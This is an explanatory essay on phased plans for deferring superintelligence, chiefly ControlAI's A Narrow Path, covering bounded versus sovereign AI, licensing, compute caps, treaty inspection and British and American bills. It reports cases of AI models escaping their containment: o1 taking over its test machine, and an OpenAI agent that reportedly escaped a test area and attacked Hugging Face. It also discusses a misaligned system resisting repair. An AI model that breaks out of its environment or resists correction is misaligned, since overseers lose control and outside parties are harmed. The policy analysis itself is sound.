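# Phased plans for deferring superintelligence: A Narrow Path, the Open Agency Architecture, viatopia and related proposals

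## What a phased plan is and why anyone would defer superintelligence

A phased plan, in AI safety and AI policy, is a proposal that divides the path to very powerful AI into stages and holds back the most dangerous or irreversible step until a later stage. The stage during which that step is off limits is the plan's interim phase. Researchers and campaigners have published several such plans in the 2020s. They disagree about many things, including which step is the dangerous one, but they all worry that people may soon do something irreversible with AI, and they want to prepare first.

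### Superintelligence, bounded AI and sovereign AI

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans, or humanity as a whole, at nearly all intellectual work. *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, compares it with the best individual humans. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) sets a much higher bar. A superintelligence would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who had ten years and the technology of 2010 to work on one problem, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo meets neither definition, because it outperforms humans only at Go.

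No superintelligence exists as of December 2026. Genewein and colleagues describe current models as already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough to match a typical person in every respect. This year, AI proved that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time under an outside force, and produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch, many with proofs that a computer can check. It also translated a 500,000-line software project into another programming language in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel. Runs like these are expensive now, but probably won't be for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.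 Anyone who wants to hold back a dangerous kind of AI for decades therefore has to plan for builders much smaller than today's leading laboratories.

An AI's capability is separate from how much people leave to its judgement. Bounded AI is AI limited in task, scope or autonomy so that people can predict, check and stop what it does. It is like hiring an electrician to replace one socket, because the job has an end, the homeowner can inspect it, and the electrician asks before opening a second wall. Sovereign AI is a superintelligence that exercises power over the world on its own judgement, without needing further human approval. The closest everyday equivalent is an irrevocable trust in which someone hands over everything they own and the trustee decides from then on what is good for the family.

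The vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014) summarises his distinction between oracles, which only answer questions, genies, which carry out a command and then wait for the next, and sovereigns, which pursue long-range objectives unprompted. Oracles and genies are bounded AI as long as people can check and stop them. But Bostrom thought that genies and sovereigns differed only slightly, and that each of the three types could more or less do the work of the others. A genie commanded to "make the world safe", for example, has in effect been given a sovereign's long-range objective. Whether an AI stays bounded depends mostly on the size of the jobs that people give it and the checks they keep in place.

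### The argument for building the limited system first

The case for sequencing runs roughly as follows.

1. Whoever builds a very capable AI will probably get something wrong, either in its goals or in the description of the job.
2. If the system is bounded, the mistake turns up in a job of limited size. People can stop the system, repair it and try again.
3. If the system is sovereign, no human approval stands between the mistake and its effects. A system more capable than people, with a goal slightly different from theirs, would also have reason to resist repair, so the mistake may be permanent.
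4. A bounded system is probably easier to get right in the first place, because its builders have to specify a task and can leave out most of what people value.
5. So people should build the bounded system first, and use the time gained to learn what they would need to know before trusting a sovereign.

*Task-directed AGI*, an article on the alignment research reference site Arbital, gives the fullest defence of the fourth step. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI about as capable as a person across most intellectual tasks.) A system that works task by task can ask its users questions before and during the work. It needs only as much power as the task requires, and because the task can be finished, the system gains nothing from continuing to work indefinitely. Explaining "cure cancer" to a machine, with all the side effects it must avoid, is hard, but plausibly less hard than explaining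 everything that matters to anyone. The article claims only a modest advantage, estimating that this approach might move the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

The fifth step depends on nobody else building a dangerous system in the meantime. The time during which someone could build an uncontrolled AI that causes a global catastrophe is called the acute risk period. (LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* defines it more widely, to include any means of destroying civilisation, such as nuclear war.) The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, built its strategy around ending that period. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Nobody can yet say with confidence what such a future looks like, so anyone who rushes to fix one in place is likely to get it badly wrong. People therefore need a stable period in which to improve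 their judgement and solve the alignment of fully autonomous systems, which means getting them to pursue what people intend. They can't have a stable period while a catastrophe may be a few years off, so the acute risks have to be dealt with first. MIRI expected that the most likely way to do this was to build an aligned AGI with the bare minimum of capabilities and use it for a small number of science and engineering tasks.

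In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also keep its capabilities low, since every extra capability is one more thing to align. He was correcting readers who took "minimal" as permission to do minimal safety work. In his view, a good design should fail safely even if the system turns out much smarter than its builders intended. A commenter on the post complained that MIRI had once aimed to build a sovereign directly and had never explained why it moved to two steps. The reasons above explain much of that change, but they are reasons of principle, and MIRI offered no measurement of how much easier the bounded system would be.

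The best-known dispute is about that gap. In the comments on the Arbital article, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that keeping a human in the loop adds little safety and severely handicaps the system. He imagined taking a genie that behaves safely when it consults its user and altering it to consult the user only occasionally, otherwise predicting what the user would have said. The altered genie, he argued, fails catastrophically only if its predictions are wrong or if the original would have failed too. He thought wrong predictions about people would mostly lead to ordinary, regrettable mistakes, while a genie that had to wait for a human at every medium-term decision would fall hopelessly behind.

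Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that Christiano was assuming the hard part was already solved. A powerful system that searches for plans its user would approve may correctly predict that the user would mistakenly approve a plan that kills them. Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that a sovereign is much harder to build safely than a cautious genie. The two never settled the disagreement, and it is hard to see how they could have when neither had fully specified the designs they were arguing about. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, a later essay on the cautious side, argues that a system which wants only to follow instructions avoids the need to specify human values precisely, and that people can use its help to correct its faults.

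Christiano's point about lost performance still holds even if Yudkowsky is right about safety. If bounded AI is slower or weaker, somebody will be tempted to build unbounded AI, and the phased plan won't gain the time it was supposed to.

### Why a competitor might hold back too

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, disputes that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, as it is often described. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith imagines two rival countries, one of them yours. If yours builds superintelligence first, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order led by you. If the rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If both hold back, the eventual risk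 of extinction falls to 10%, and the resulting world order is somewhere between one you lead and one the rival leads.

If its rival is racing, a country should race too, because doing so lowers the risk of extinction and leads to a world order it prefers if humanity survives. If the rival is holding back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so the choice depends on how much the country prefers its own world order to a shared one. Suppose it values extinction at 0 and its own order at 1. Racing is then worth 0.5, and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared order, so restraint is better whenever the country values the shared order above about 0.56. If the shared order is exactly halfway between the two countries' preferences, the country should hold back unless it values a rival-led world at less than one ninth of its own.

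This is closer to a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too, but has to trust that the other will. The percentages are invented, and Carlsmith does not claim that the real incentives favour restraint. A government that thinks the risk of extinction is negligible would race whatever the other side did, and would not want an agreement. But the model shows that deferring superintelligence can be in each side's own interest if both believe in the danger.

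### The four parts of a plan

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, Carlsmith (2025) describes each developer as having a capability frontier, the most powerful AI it has built, and a safety range, the most powerful AI it could build safely. Restraint keeps the frontier from moving past the range, but only safety research widens the range, so waiting does not by itself make anything safer. Developers also need good methods of evaluating risk to know where the frontier and the range lie. Carlsmith treats a global pause and safe access to limited AI as two possible "waystations", intermediate goals that should make the remaining work easier but still require a plan for what to do next.

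A phased plan has four parts: what it holds back, what people build in the meantime, who enforces the restriction, and the exit condition, which is what must be true before an interim phase may end. The later sections examine each plan by these four parts.

*Preventing unsafe superintelligence*, a short proposal by the futurist David Wood (2024), would have governments prohibit specific steps that might lead to superintelligence, such as AI that improves other AI at machine speed. Meanwhile, people would go on developing "passive" AI for uses such as medicine and energy, along with a science of intelligence good enough to predict what a new system can do before anyone switches it on. An international agreement that includes both the United States and China would enforce the prohibition through monitoring and share AI's benefits with countries that give up their own ambitions. If the science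 goes well, a single global body might then build superintelligence, but if not, governments would tighten the restriction to cover every basic improvement in AI.

Three of the four parts are reasonably clear, but the exit condition is vague because Wood does not say who decides that the science has gone well, or by what test. This weakness is common in phased plans. If nobody can meet the exit condition, or recognise when someone has, the interim phase becomes a permanent ban. Carlsmith calls this result "costly non-failure", meaning that humanity keeps control but gives up some of the main benefits of superintelligence, a loss that critics of delay weigh heavily. If the condition is too easy to meet, the phase ends before it has achieved its purpose.

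Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is that enforcement tends to concentrate power in whoever runs it. Bounded AI adds to this problem because it does what its users tell it to. Arbital notes that the makers of a sovereign are tempted to misuse it mainly while they are building it, whereas the users of a task-directed system are tempted for as long as they have it.

### What a plan can defer

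"Deferring superintelligence" can mean putting off any of three things. The most obvious is building it at all. Such a plan doesn't depend on a superintelligence behaving safely, because none would exist, but it has to restrain everyone on Earth who could build one, and their number grows every year as computing gets cheaper.

A plan can also allow people to build a very powerful AI but put off giving it authority. The system may design, predict or carry out an approved task, while people keep the power to refuse. The challenge is then to engineer limits and show that they will hold against a system that may be more capable than the people who set them. Grace points out that human review could fall short if an AI unknowingly misunderstands its users' values, because a preview of its plans may leave out the detail they would have objected to.

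People could also defer choosing humanity's final goals, that is, what kind of future to aim for and who or what should count in it. They could leave these goals open even after superintelligence exists and has considerable authority, as long as nobody uses it to make one answer permanent. Or they could ban superintelligence for a century and, in the meantime, fix their goals under a regime that no one could later remove. Delaying superintelligence therefore does not guarantee that the choice of goals stays open.

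*A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, would defer building superintelligence for at least twenty years. Other proposals would also defer building it, through caps on computing power or, in Plan A, through an agreement between the United States and China. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, would defer handing authority to AI, using a powerful but tightly checked AI as a stopgap and leaving harder problems for later. MacAskill would defer choosing final goals. His word "viatopia" means a halfway stage from which society is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future, even though nobody yet knows what that future is. One version of it is the "long reflection", a period in which a safe humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible.

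## A Narrow Path: the national measures meant to prevent superintelligence for twenty years

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024 as a plan for policymakers who already accept that superintelligence could drive humanity extinct. Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and their colleagues divided it into three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately adopt domestic laws and institutions to stop anyone from building superintelligence for the next twenty years. Phase 1 would add an international system to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states, and Phase 2 would develop the science of building powerful AI under human control.

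A Narrow Path does little to persuade anyone who doubts the danger. A commenter who checked the introduction against its footnotes judged that about half of its factual claims were supported. For the claim that people can create an AI that rivals humanity, the paper cited a March 2023 magazine article whose writer credited ChatGPT with an IQ of 155. The commenter still thought the claim was probably true, and this year's results in mathematics have made it easier to defend. For readers who accept the danger, the main questions about Phase 0 are whether its measures would work and what their drawbacks would be.

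### Why twenty years

Miotti, who founded ControlAI, explained the twenty-year figure in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He and his co-authors expected superintelligence within three to fifteen years, so a twenty-year ban has to last beyond that range. He also called the figure a "forcing function". It is hard to tell whether a policy that "reduces risk" is good enough, but with a fixed period they could go through the whole set of measures and ask whether they really expected it to stop superintelligence for that long. He likened this to checking a mathematical proof.

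Miotti justified the twenty-year figure mostly by how long governments take to act. Countries would have to set up regulators, reach agreement with each other and lay the foundations of a new science. He thought they could do all this in under twenty years if they hurried, but he wanted a margin because people habitually underestimate how long big projects take, and this deadline is too important to miss. He said that people with experience of building institutions tend to worry that twenty years is too short.

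The twenty-year figure is therefore a rough guess about institutions and basic science, not an estimate of how long researchers need to learn to control a superintelligence. Nobody has such an estimate. Miotti agreed with his interviewer, Gus Docker, that the principle is to wait as long as the problem takes to solve, and that twenty years gives people something definite to rally around.

He expects AI to keep advancing during the twenty years. Even without superintelligence, he expects it to automate the vast majority of labour at current rates, and to change work and education completely within five to ten years. This makes the plan easier to win support for, but it makes the regulator's job harder. Phase 0 would allow an AI that can do most people's jobs but criminalise one that surpasses people at general tasks, although the gap in capability between them is small.

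Docker also objected that stopping everyone on Earth from building something requires an authoritarian level of control. Miotti replied that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in the back garden either, and few people call that totalitarian. He added that while dangerous AI needs large, visible data centres, governments can control it without looking into anyone's home, but once it has spread, they can control it only with far more surveillance. This is a reasonable argument for acting early, but it gets weaker with every year that governments don't act.

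### AIs that can break out

Phase 0 has four conditions. AIs must not improve other AIs, must not be able to break out of their environment, must not be "unbounded", and must not reach a superhuman level of general intelligence. Miotti considers the first two foundational, because an AI that can improve itself or break out of its environment makes every other limit on it useless. The ban on AIs improving AIs has been the most disputed of the four.

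Miotti wrote the breakout condition as a precaution and was surprised at how soon an example appeared. In September 2024, OpenAI's report on its model o1 described a test in which the model had to solve a hacking puzzle. The puzzle was broken, but the model gained control of the virtual machine (a simulated computer) running the test, started a new copy of the environment and solved the puzzle there. It never left OpenAI's server, so Miotti counted this as escaping one of several layers.

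More serious cases followed. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) describes an OpenAI agent that escaped a secure test area in July 2026 and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agent was reportedly out for a week before OpenAI realised.

Under Phase 0, the developer would have to show that its system cannot do this. A developer that discovered such an ability would have to remove or constrain it, and if that proved impossible, the system "shouldn't be around". Docker suggested that companies would want to prevent escapes anyway. Miotti answered that a system with free access to everything is also more useful in the short term, so companies have an incentive to allow that access too. A later ControlAI brief for legislators, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, went further and proposed that a regulator could stop an AI from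 using outside networks, even where someone had authorised the access, if the regulator judged the scope of that access unsafe by design.

Whether an AI "can break out" depends on the container as much as on the AI. A test environment that held last year's model may not hold this year's. Escaping also takes the same skill as finding security holes so they can be fixed, and a model that can find them in the Linux kernel can presumably find one in a test environment. A regulator would therefore have to demand much stronger containers or forbid the best security models, and a developer can't tell from the condition as written which to expect.

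### What ControlAI means by "bounded"

ControlAI uses "bounded" in a narrower sense. An AI is bounded if its developer can say in advance, with good reason, what the AI will not be able to do.

Miotti's easiest case is an image-recognition system that looks for cancer. It was trained only on medical images, it can output only text, and nothing connected to it can run code, so its developer can be confident that it won't hack anything. AlphaFold is far more powerful, but it only predicts protein structures. He contrasts these systems with large general models, whose developers don't know what the models can do until training finishes and sometimes discover new abilities a year later.

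Docker took this to mean that "unbounded" is another word for "general", but Miotti disagreed. In his view, a general system could count as bounded if its developer showed that it lacked each capability of concern, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon. The developer might prove that the training data contained no chemistry and that the model had not inferred any from the other data. Miotti would let companies choose their own method. The developer's evidence would form part of a safety case, a structured argument that a given system will not cause specified harms. Under ControlAI's brief, nobody may develop or deploy an AI without one.

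Because the condition uses the word "develop", a developer would need a safety case before training, and would have to predict the finished model's abilities from its design. Miotti himself says that nobody can do this. The known scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its computing power and data, predict that a larger model will be better overall, but not the size at which it will become persuasive or code at a given human level. A strict reading of the condition would therefore probably stop every general model at the frontier, including any that were far from superintelligence. If regulators accepted tests of the finished model instead, they would let through the systems that Miotti complains about, whose abilities are discovered long after release.

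### Licences, computing power and the regulator

A limit on general intelligence requires some way of measuring it. Miotti compares the present state of the field to physics before anyone had a good thermometer, and he accepts computing power as the best available stand-in. ControlAI proposes three licences:

- A training licence, for anyone who wants to train a model with more than 10^25 computing operations (FLOP). The applicant has to present plans for reducing risk, including how it would shut the system down.
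- A compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second. The holder has to track its hardware and know who its customers are.
- An application licence, for anyone who builds on a licensed model. Approval is automatic unless the application makes the model significantly more capable.

An operator small enough to escape the compute licence could not practically train a model large enough to need a training licence on its own. A data centre at the compute threshold of 10^17 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, would have to run at full speed for 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach the training threshold of 10^25 operations. Ten such sites working together could do it in about four months.

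One weakness of the training limit is that a model below 10^25 operations may still be dangerous, because better algorithms keep lowering the computing power that a given ability requires. Miotti concedes this and adds that a model can perform better by using more computing power when it answers, which the limit does not capture. The brief therefore applies the prohibitions to models of every size and has an AI Safety Board, with scientific advisers, set the thresholds.

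The regulator could stop a training run or a whole project, permanently revoke a licence, have a team dismissed and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases it could dissolve the company and auction its assets. The brief adds the power to delete AI systems. A Narrow Path also calls for national regulators to be adequately independent of politicians, which is much less realistic in some countries, especially China, than in others.

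*A Narrow Path* would require cloud providers to maintain a way of shutting down a customer's AI. One commenter pointed out that whoever controls the switch may hesitate to use it, because a shutdown costs the provider and the developer a lot of money. The commenter suggested giving the switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if it shut them down needlessly. On rereading the plan, the commenter decided that this was probably already the intention, with the provider's switch as a stopgap until chips carried built-in controls. Giving the regulator the switch solves the problem of hesitation, but it also lets a government agency turn off any large data centre in the country, so anyone worried about concentrated power will want a court to supervise its use.

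### AIs that improve AIs, and the dispute over "found systems"

A Narrow Path proposes a ban on AIs improving AIs that would not also outlaw spellcheckers and compilers. It defines a class of "found systems", and the ban applies only when a found system improves a found system. A model like ChatGPT is a found system because its developers don't write the billions of numbers inside it. They write a program that uses mathematical optimisation to search for numbers that work. Ordinary software is not a found system, because a person designs and writes it.

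In the interview, Miotti gave examples of what would be allowed. People could keep improving AIs themselves, and handwritten code could optimise other handwritten code. An AI could transcribe and review a meeting about AI development, and Nvidia could use AI to design chips, even though better chips lead to better AI. He wants to prevent GPT-4 from "considerably" helping with the development of GPT-5. When Docker asked about an OpenAI researcher who has a language model write some of the code for the company's next system, Miotti called the case "quite interesting" and said that such cases lie on a spectrum and that courts would settle the borderline ones.

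A critic in the comments on the plan thought it should drop this ban and keep the other three conditions. In the critic's view, the ban would address few threats that the other conditions did not already cover, or would address them ineffectively, and no version would be both strict enough to be useful and popular enough to pass. The critic preferred a less burdensome plan that relied more on reacting to dangers as they appeared.

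The authors asked whether the critic still found the ban too onerous after reading the policy itself. They argued that it covers only found systems, so it affects a very small subset of all AI activities and leaves most harmless software alone. The reply was that nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, runs on numbers found by optimisation, so the ban is still fairly onerous.

The rejoinder is right about the definition. "Found system" covers practically everything people now call AI, which is "a very small subset" only of all the world's software. But a system can fall under the definition without falling under the ban. ChatGPT would remain legal, and so would using it to write a hospital's booking software. The law would forbid using it to build its successor. This would burden a few companies very heavily and almost everyone else hardly at all, which is more or less the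 aim of A Narrow Path.

The definition doesn't settle the hard cases. At a modern AI company, the system giving the help and the system receiving it are both found systems, so those two parts of the test are always met. Whether the rule applies then depends on whether the help is "considerable", and A Narrow Path doesn't say how to measure that. The critic's charge that the rule must be either too strict or too weak therefore still applies to the threshold for "considerable" help.

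Miotti seems to have the stronger argument on whether the ban adds much. If AIs improve each other at machine speed, people can no longer follow what is happening, and a regulator can learn little about next month's system from a safety case for this month's. The other three conditions all depend on a system staying roughly as it was when someone checked it.

### The ban and OpenAI's research agents

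In 2024, GPT-4 helping with GPT-5 was an illustration, but this kind of help is now ordinary work. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks handed to them that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices.

Spending that much per researcher per day seems to meet any reading of "considerably". OpenAI would therefore have been in breach of the ban in March, and further in breach by October.

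The 46% is a limited measure. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and presumably favour those an agent is likely to finish. A four-hour task is also a small piece of a research programme, so the figure does not mean that AI does 46% of the research or that progress has sped up by any particular amount. These limits would not help OpenAI in court, because the ban applies to the help itself, however much it accelerates progress.

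The breakdown by type of work is more awkward for ControlAI, because the work that agents already do best is among the hardest to classify. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, and at 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. An agent that watches a training run and reports a fault might count as improving the new model, or it might be more like the software that transcribes the meeting. If it also restarts the run with a better setting, it is clearly improving the model, and the two actions may be a few seconds apart in the same log. An inspector would have to read the logs of thousands of small tasks, probably with the help of another AI.

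The ban would also be harder to comply with now than when A Narrow Path was written. A company could then have complied by giving up a convenience, but now it would have to reorganise its research and hire people to do the work that AI agents do. This makes the critic's prediction that the ban would be unpopular more plausible, at least among the companies. But A Narrow Path proposes the ban in order to slow development, and a ban that placed no burden on the leading developers would not slow them down.

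A milder rule would allow AIs to improve AIs only with human approval. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a version in which no AI should be able to improve itself or others without explicit human approval and assistance, and notes that nobody has settled what counts as meaningful approval. This matters because, in the work OpenAI measured, a person gave approval of a sort by handing each of those tasks to an agent, which then completed nearly half of them without assistance. The paper's own recommendations are more modest. They include that developers should still thoroughly understand how their systems are trained and tested as the work becomes automated, and should have tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power inside the company.

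The think tank IFP proposes "pacing" instead of a ban. Policymakers would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that passed a threshold would face incentives to move computing power and staff from that work to spreading the benefits of existing AI or making automated research safer. Pacing avoids the all-or-nothing question of what counts as help, but it permits much of what Phase 0 would forbid. It also depends on someone noticing that a company has passed a threshold while there is still time to respond.

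### From the plan to Parliament

ControlAI tries to get such laws passed through its Direct Institutional Plan of 2025. The group drafts specific policies, then tries to brief every relevant lawmaker, official and journalist in person and asks each to take a public position. It began with cold emails and calls to British parliamentarians in December 2024. Miotti, who posts as Andrea (2026), reports that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers across several countries and more than 90 offices in the US Congress, with a staff of fewer than fifteen. About half of the British lawmakers it briefed later supported the campaign.

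The most detailed assessment comes from lgonza and a co-author, who counted 125 British supporters by 5 May 2026. Both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and was founded with help from some of its staff, and they declare the conflict of interest. Ninety-three of the supporters sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and the other 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff had recruited them in sixteen months.

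The two authors compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that its speed was at or near the top. Zero Hour, a climate and nature campaign that they consider the closest match, had gained the support of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year, compared with about 94 a year for ControlAI.

The comparison makes ControlAI look somewhat better than it should, because it mixes different kinds of legislator. Only about 46 of ControlAI's supporters were members of the House of Commons. That is about 35 a year, roughly the same rate as Zero Hour, which has 192 MPs. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in twelve months with three to five people working on it. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, the campaign behind the Climate Change Act, collected signatures from 412 MPs in three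 and a half years.

Those campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. The People's Pledge had a large body of Eurosceptic MPs and a friendly press to draw on, and the Big Ask asked MPs only to sign a parliamentary motion, which commits them to very little. ControlAI started with no contacts and a subject that most lawmakers had never thought about. It also faced a much larger lobby. lgonza and the co-author found at least 530 ministerial meetings between late 2024 and the end of 2025 that involved the AI industry or its supporters, and about one that involved ControlAI. They warn that this is not a like-for-like comparison, since ControlAI concentrates on backbenchers. On balance, ControlAI recruited MPs about as fast as a good climate campaign, on a much stranger subject, and did very well in the Lords.

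In their statement, the 125 recognised the risk of extinction, described superintelligent AI as a danger to national and global security, and asked Britain to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems. They did not ask for a ban, let alone one lasting twenty years. A better measure of support for Phase 0 is a letter of 11 September 2026, in which more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on building superintelligence in the UK (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

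### Where the British measures stand

Lawmakers working with ControlAI have tried two kinds of legislation in Britain. The more modest would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or human life on a large scale. The Labour MP Alex Sobel and a cross-party group tabled it on 18 March 2026 as NC12, an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it.

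ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence oddly, as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". The definition depends on the harm a system could do rather than its intelligence. A court would find this easier to apply than a comparison with human intelligence, but an AI well short of superintelligence might meet the definition. The agent that attacked Hugging Face had arguably already met the part about escaping oversight.

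In September the UK government rejected the idea of a kill switch. A Cabinet Office spokesperson argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is far more worried about superintelligence than the government is, similarly told the BBC that switching off a model in Britain would do little to protect people there from superintelligences built in the United States.

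The objection is valid, and A Narrow Path includes a Phase 1 because national laws are not enough. This is a reason not to rely on the switch alone, but Britain could still need one to stop a dangerous system running in a British data centre.

The government has since moved towards inspection. On 19 October it tabled its own amendment to the same bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reads the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Phase 0 would need such powers, though the government has not attached them to any prohibition.

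The more ambitious measure is the ban itself, proposed in the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026. The bill would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligence, restrict precursors and start negotiations on an international agreement, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026). Sobel used a procedure that lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Such bills very rarely pass without the government's support, which this one lacks. On the day Sobel introduced it, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government was instead "exploring" narrower action on national security risks.

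The bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, was scheduled for 13 November. The following week, the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was due to open the first debate on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that Lake would ask the government to use its 2027 G20 presidency to lead international cooperation. Burnham has described Britain as "uniquely positioned" to broker such cooperation, so this request may get further than the ban.

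### The American bill

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It is broader than the British bill. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connects both bills to growing fear that powerful systems will escape human control.

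Reason, a libertarian magazine, covered the bill in November under the headline *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. This is the dispute over found systems on a larger scale. A law that forbids only superintelligence would apply too late to prevent it, so the drafters also prohibit precursors. A list of precursors written in 2026 is likely to describe products people already use.

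The bill has not become law. Sanders repeated his call for a pause and a ban in a Senate speech in early December, but Casar had by then named a narrower goal, a ban on recursive self-improvement (AIs improving AIs), as a priority for the next Congress. In 2024 the critic of *A Narrow Path* had judged this ban the condition least likely to win support. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to introduce a new one.

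## A Narrow Path: the international order and the science that would end the halt

In Phase 1 of ControlAI's *A Narrow Path*, "Stability", countries would sign a treaty and set up international bodies so that neither rivalry between states nor secret projects could undo their national bans. In Phase 2, "Flourishing", scientists would use the time gained to learn how to build very capable AI that people can control.

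### The treaty and its inspectors

ControlAI's treaty is one of a growing number of such proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares those published since 2023. ControlAI takes most of the treaty's design from nuclear arms control, beginning with non-proliferation.

In his interview with the Future of Life Institute, released on 25 October 2024, Miotti gave two reasons for keeping the most dangerous systems in few hands. The first was that each additional country or company with access adds another chance for something to go wrong. The second was that proliferation weakens the agreement, because a government that has limited its own AI starts to question those limits when it sees others racing ahead. He would rule out publishing the weights of sufficiently powerful systems, which are the numbers inside a model that let anyone with suitable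 hardware run it. This could be a big change, since Chinese companies now publish the weights of models only some months behind the world's best.

An International AI Safety Commission would carry out inspections, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites. It would track the world's AI computing power, check that each member licenses its developers and enforces the safety conditions of Phase 0, and help members monitor each other. Miotti thinks inspectors can track computing power much as they track uranium, because a large data centre is expensive, uses a great deal of electricity and needs chips from a very short supply chain. He also pointed out that an AI agent, unlike a warhead, acts on its own and can anticipate what the people guarding it will do.

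ControlAI also borrows the idea of breakout time, which in nuclear policy is how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb once it decided to. The treaty would cap the total computing power of any single data centre. Anyone attempting a prohibited training run would then have to smuggle in more chips or wait years for the run to finish, and inspectors could calculate in advance how long that would take.

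The breakout time would shrink as algorithms improved. Suppose that a forbidden model would take a little over three years to train in the largest permitted data centre. If better algorithms halve the required number of operations every year, then after three years the same data centre could train it in under five months. To keep the breakout time constant, the treaty's members would have to lower the cap every year and switch off machines that were legal when their owners installed them. A commenter on *A Narrow Path* considered this its primary weakness, because monitoring large data centres does little to stop progress in algorithms.

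Miotti's interviewer, Docker, suggested that a developer could also get around the cap by spreading one training run over a hundred data centres. If the work divided perfectly, a run of three years would take twelve days. Miotti answered that it doesn't divide well, because chips in distant buildings exchange data slowly, and that the treaty's members would monitor for such attempts and impose sanctions on countries that made them. But slow data exchange only makes the run less efficient, and engineers can improve that. Monitoring would require inspectors to know what a hundred data centres were doing, whereas the cap was attractive because they could rely on the size of each building. In the longer term, Miotti hopes for chips that can verify whether a training run has a licence, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others are working on.

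Docker also asked how the United States and China would agree to this. Miotti cited the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the bans on human cloning, while acknowledging that countries sometimes cheat. The IAEA is the most relevant of these precedents, because it has inspectors and some of the countries it inspects have wanted nuclear weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention is a weaker one, because it has no inspectorate and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. The cloning bans were easy to accept because cloning offers a government very little advantage over its rivals.

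Miotti argued more convincingly that a country that wants to prevent superintelligence everywhere, and can't get others to agree, would have to force them, and some of them have nuclear weapons. He does not believe that one country could take control of the technology worldwide without a war. Governments should therefore try cooperation first, even if they doubt it will work.

### GUARD and the reward for joining

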